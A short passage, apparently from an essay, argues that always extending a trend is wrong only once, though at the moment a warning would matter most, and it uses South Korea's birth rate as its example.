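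Extending the trend would not have worked forever. Alexander mentions that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year. If a trend lasts twenty years and then stops, someone who predicts its end every year will be wrong nineteen times before being right, while someone who always extends it will be wrong only once, but in the year when a correct warning would have been most useful.
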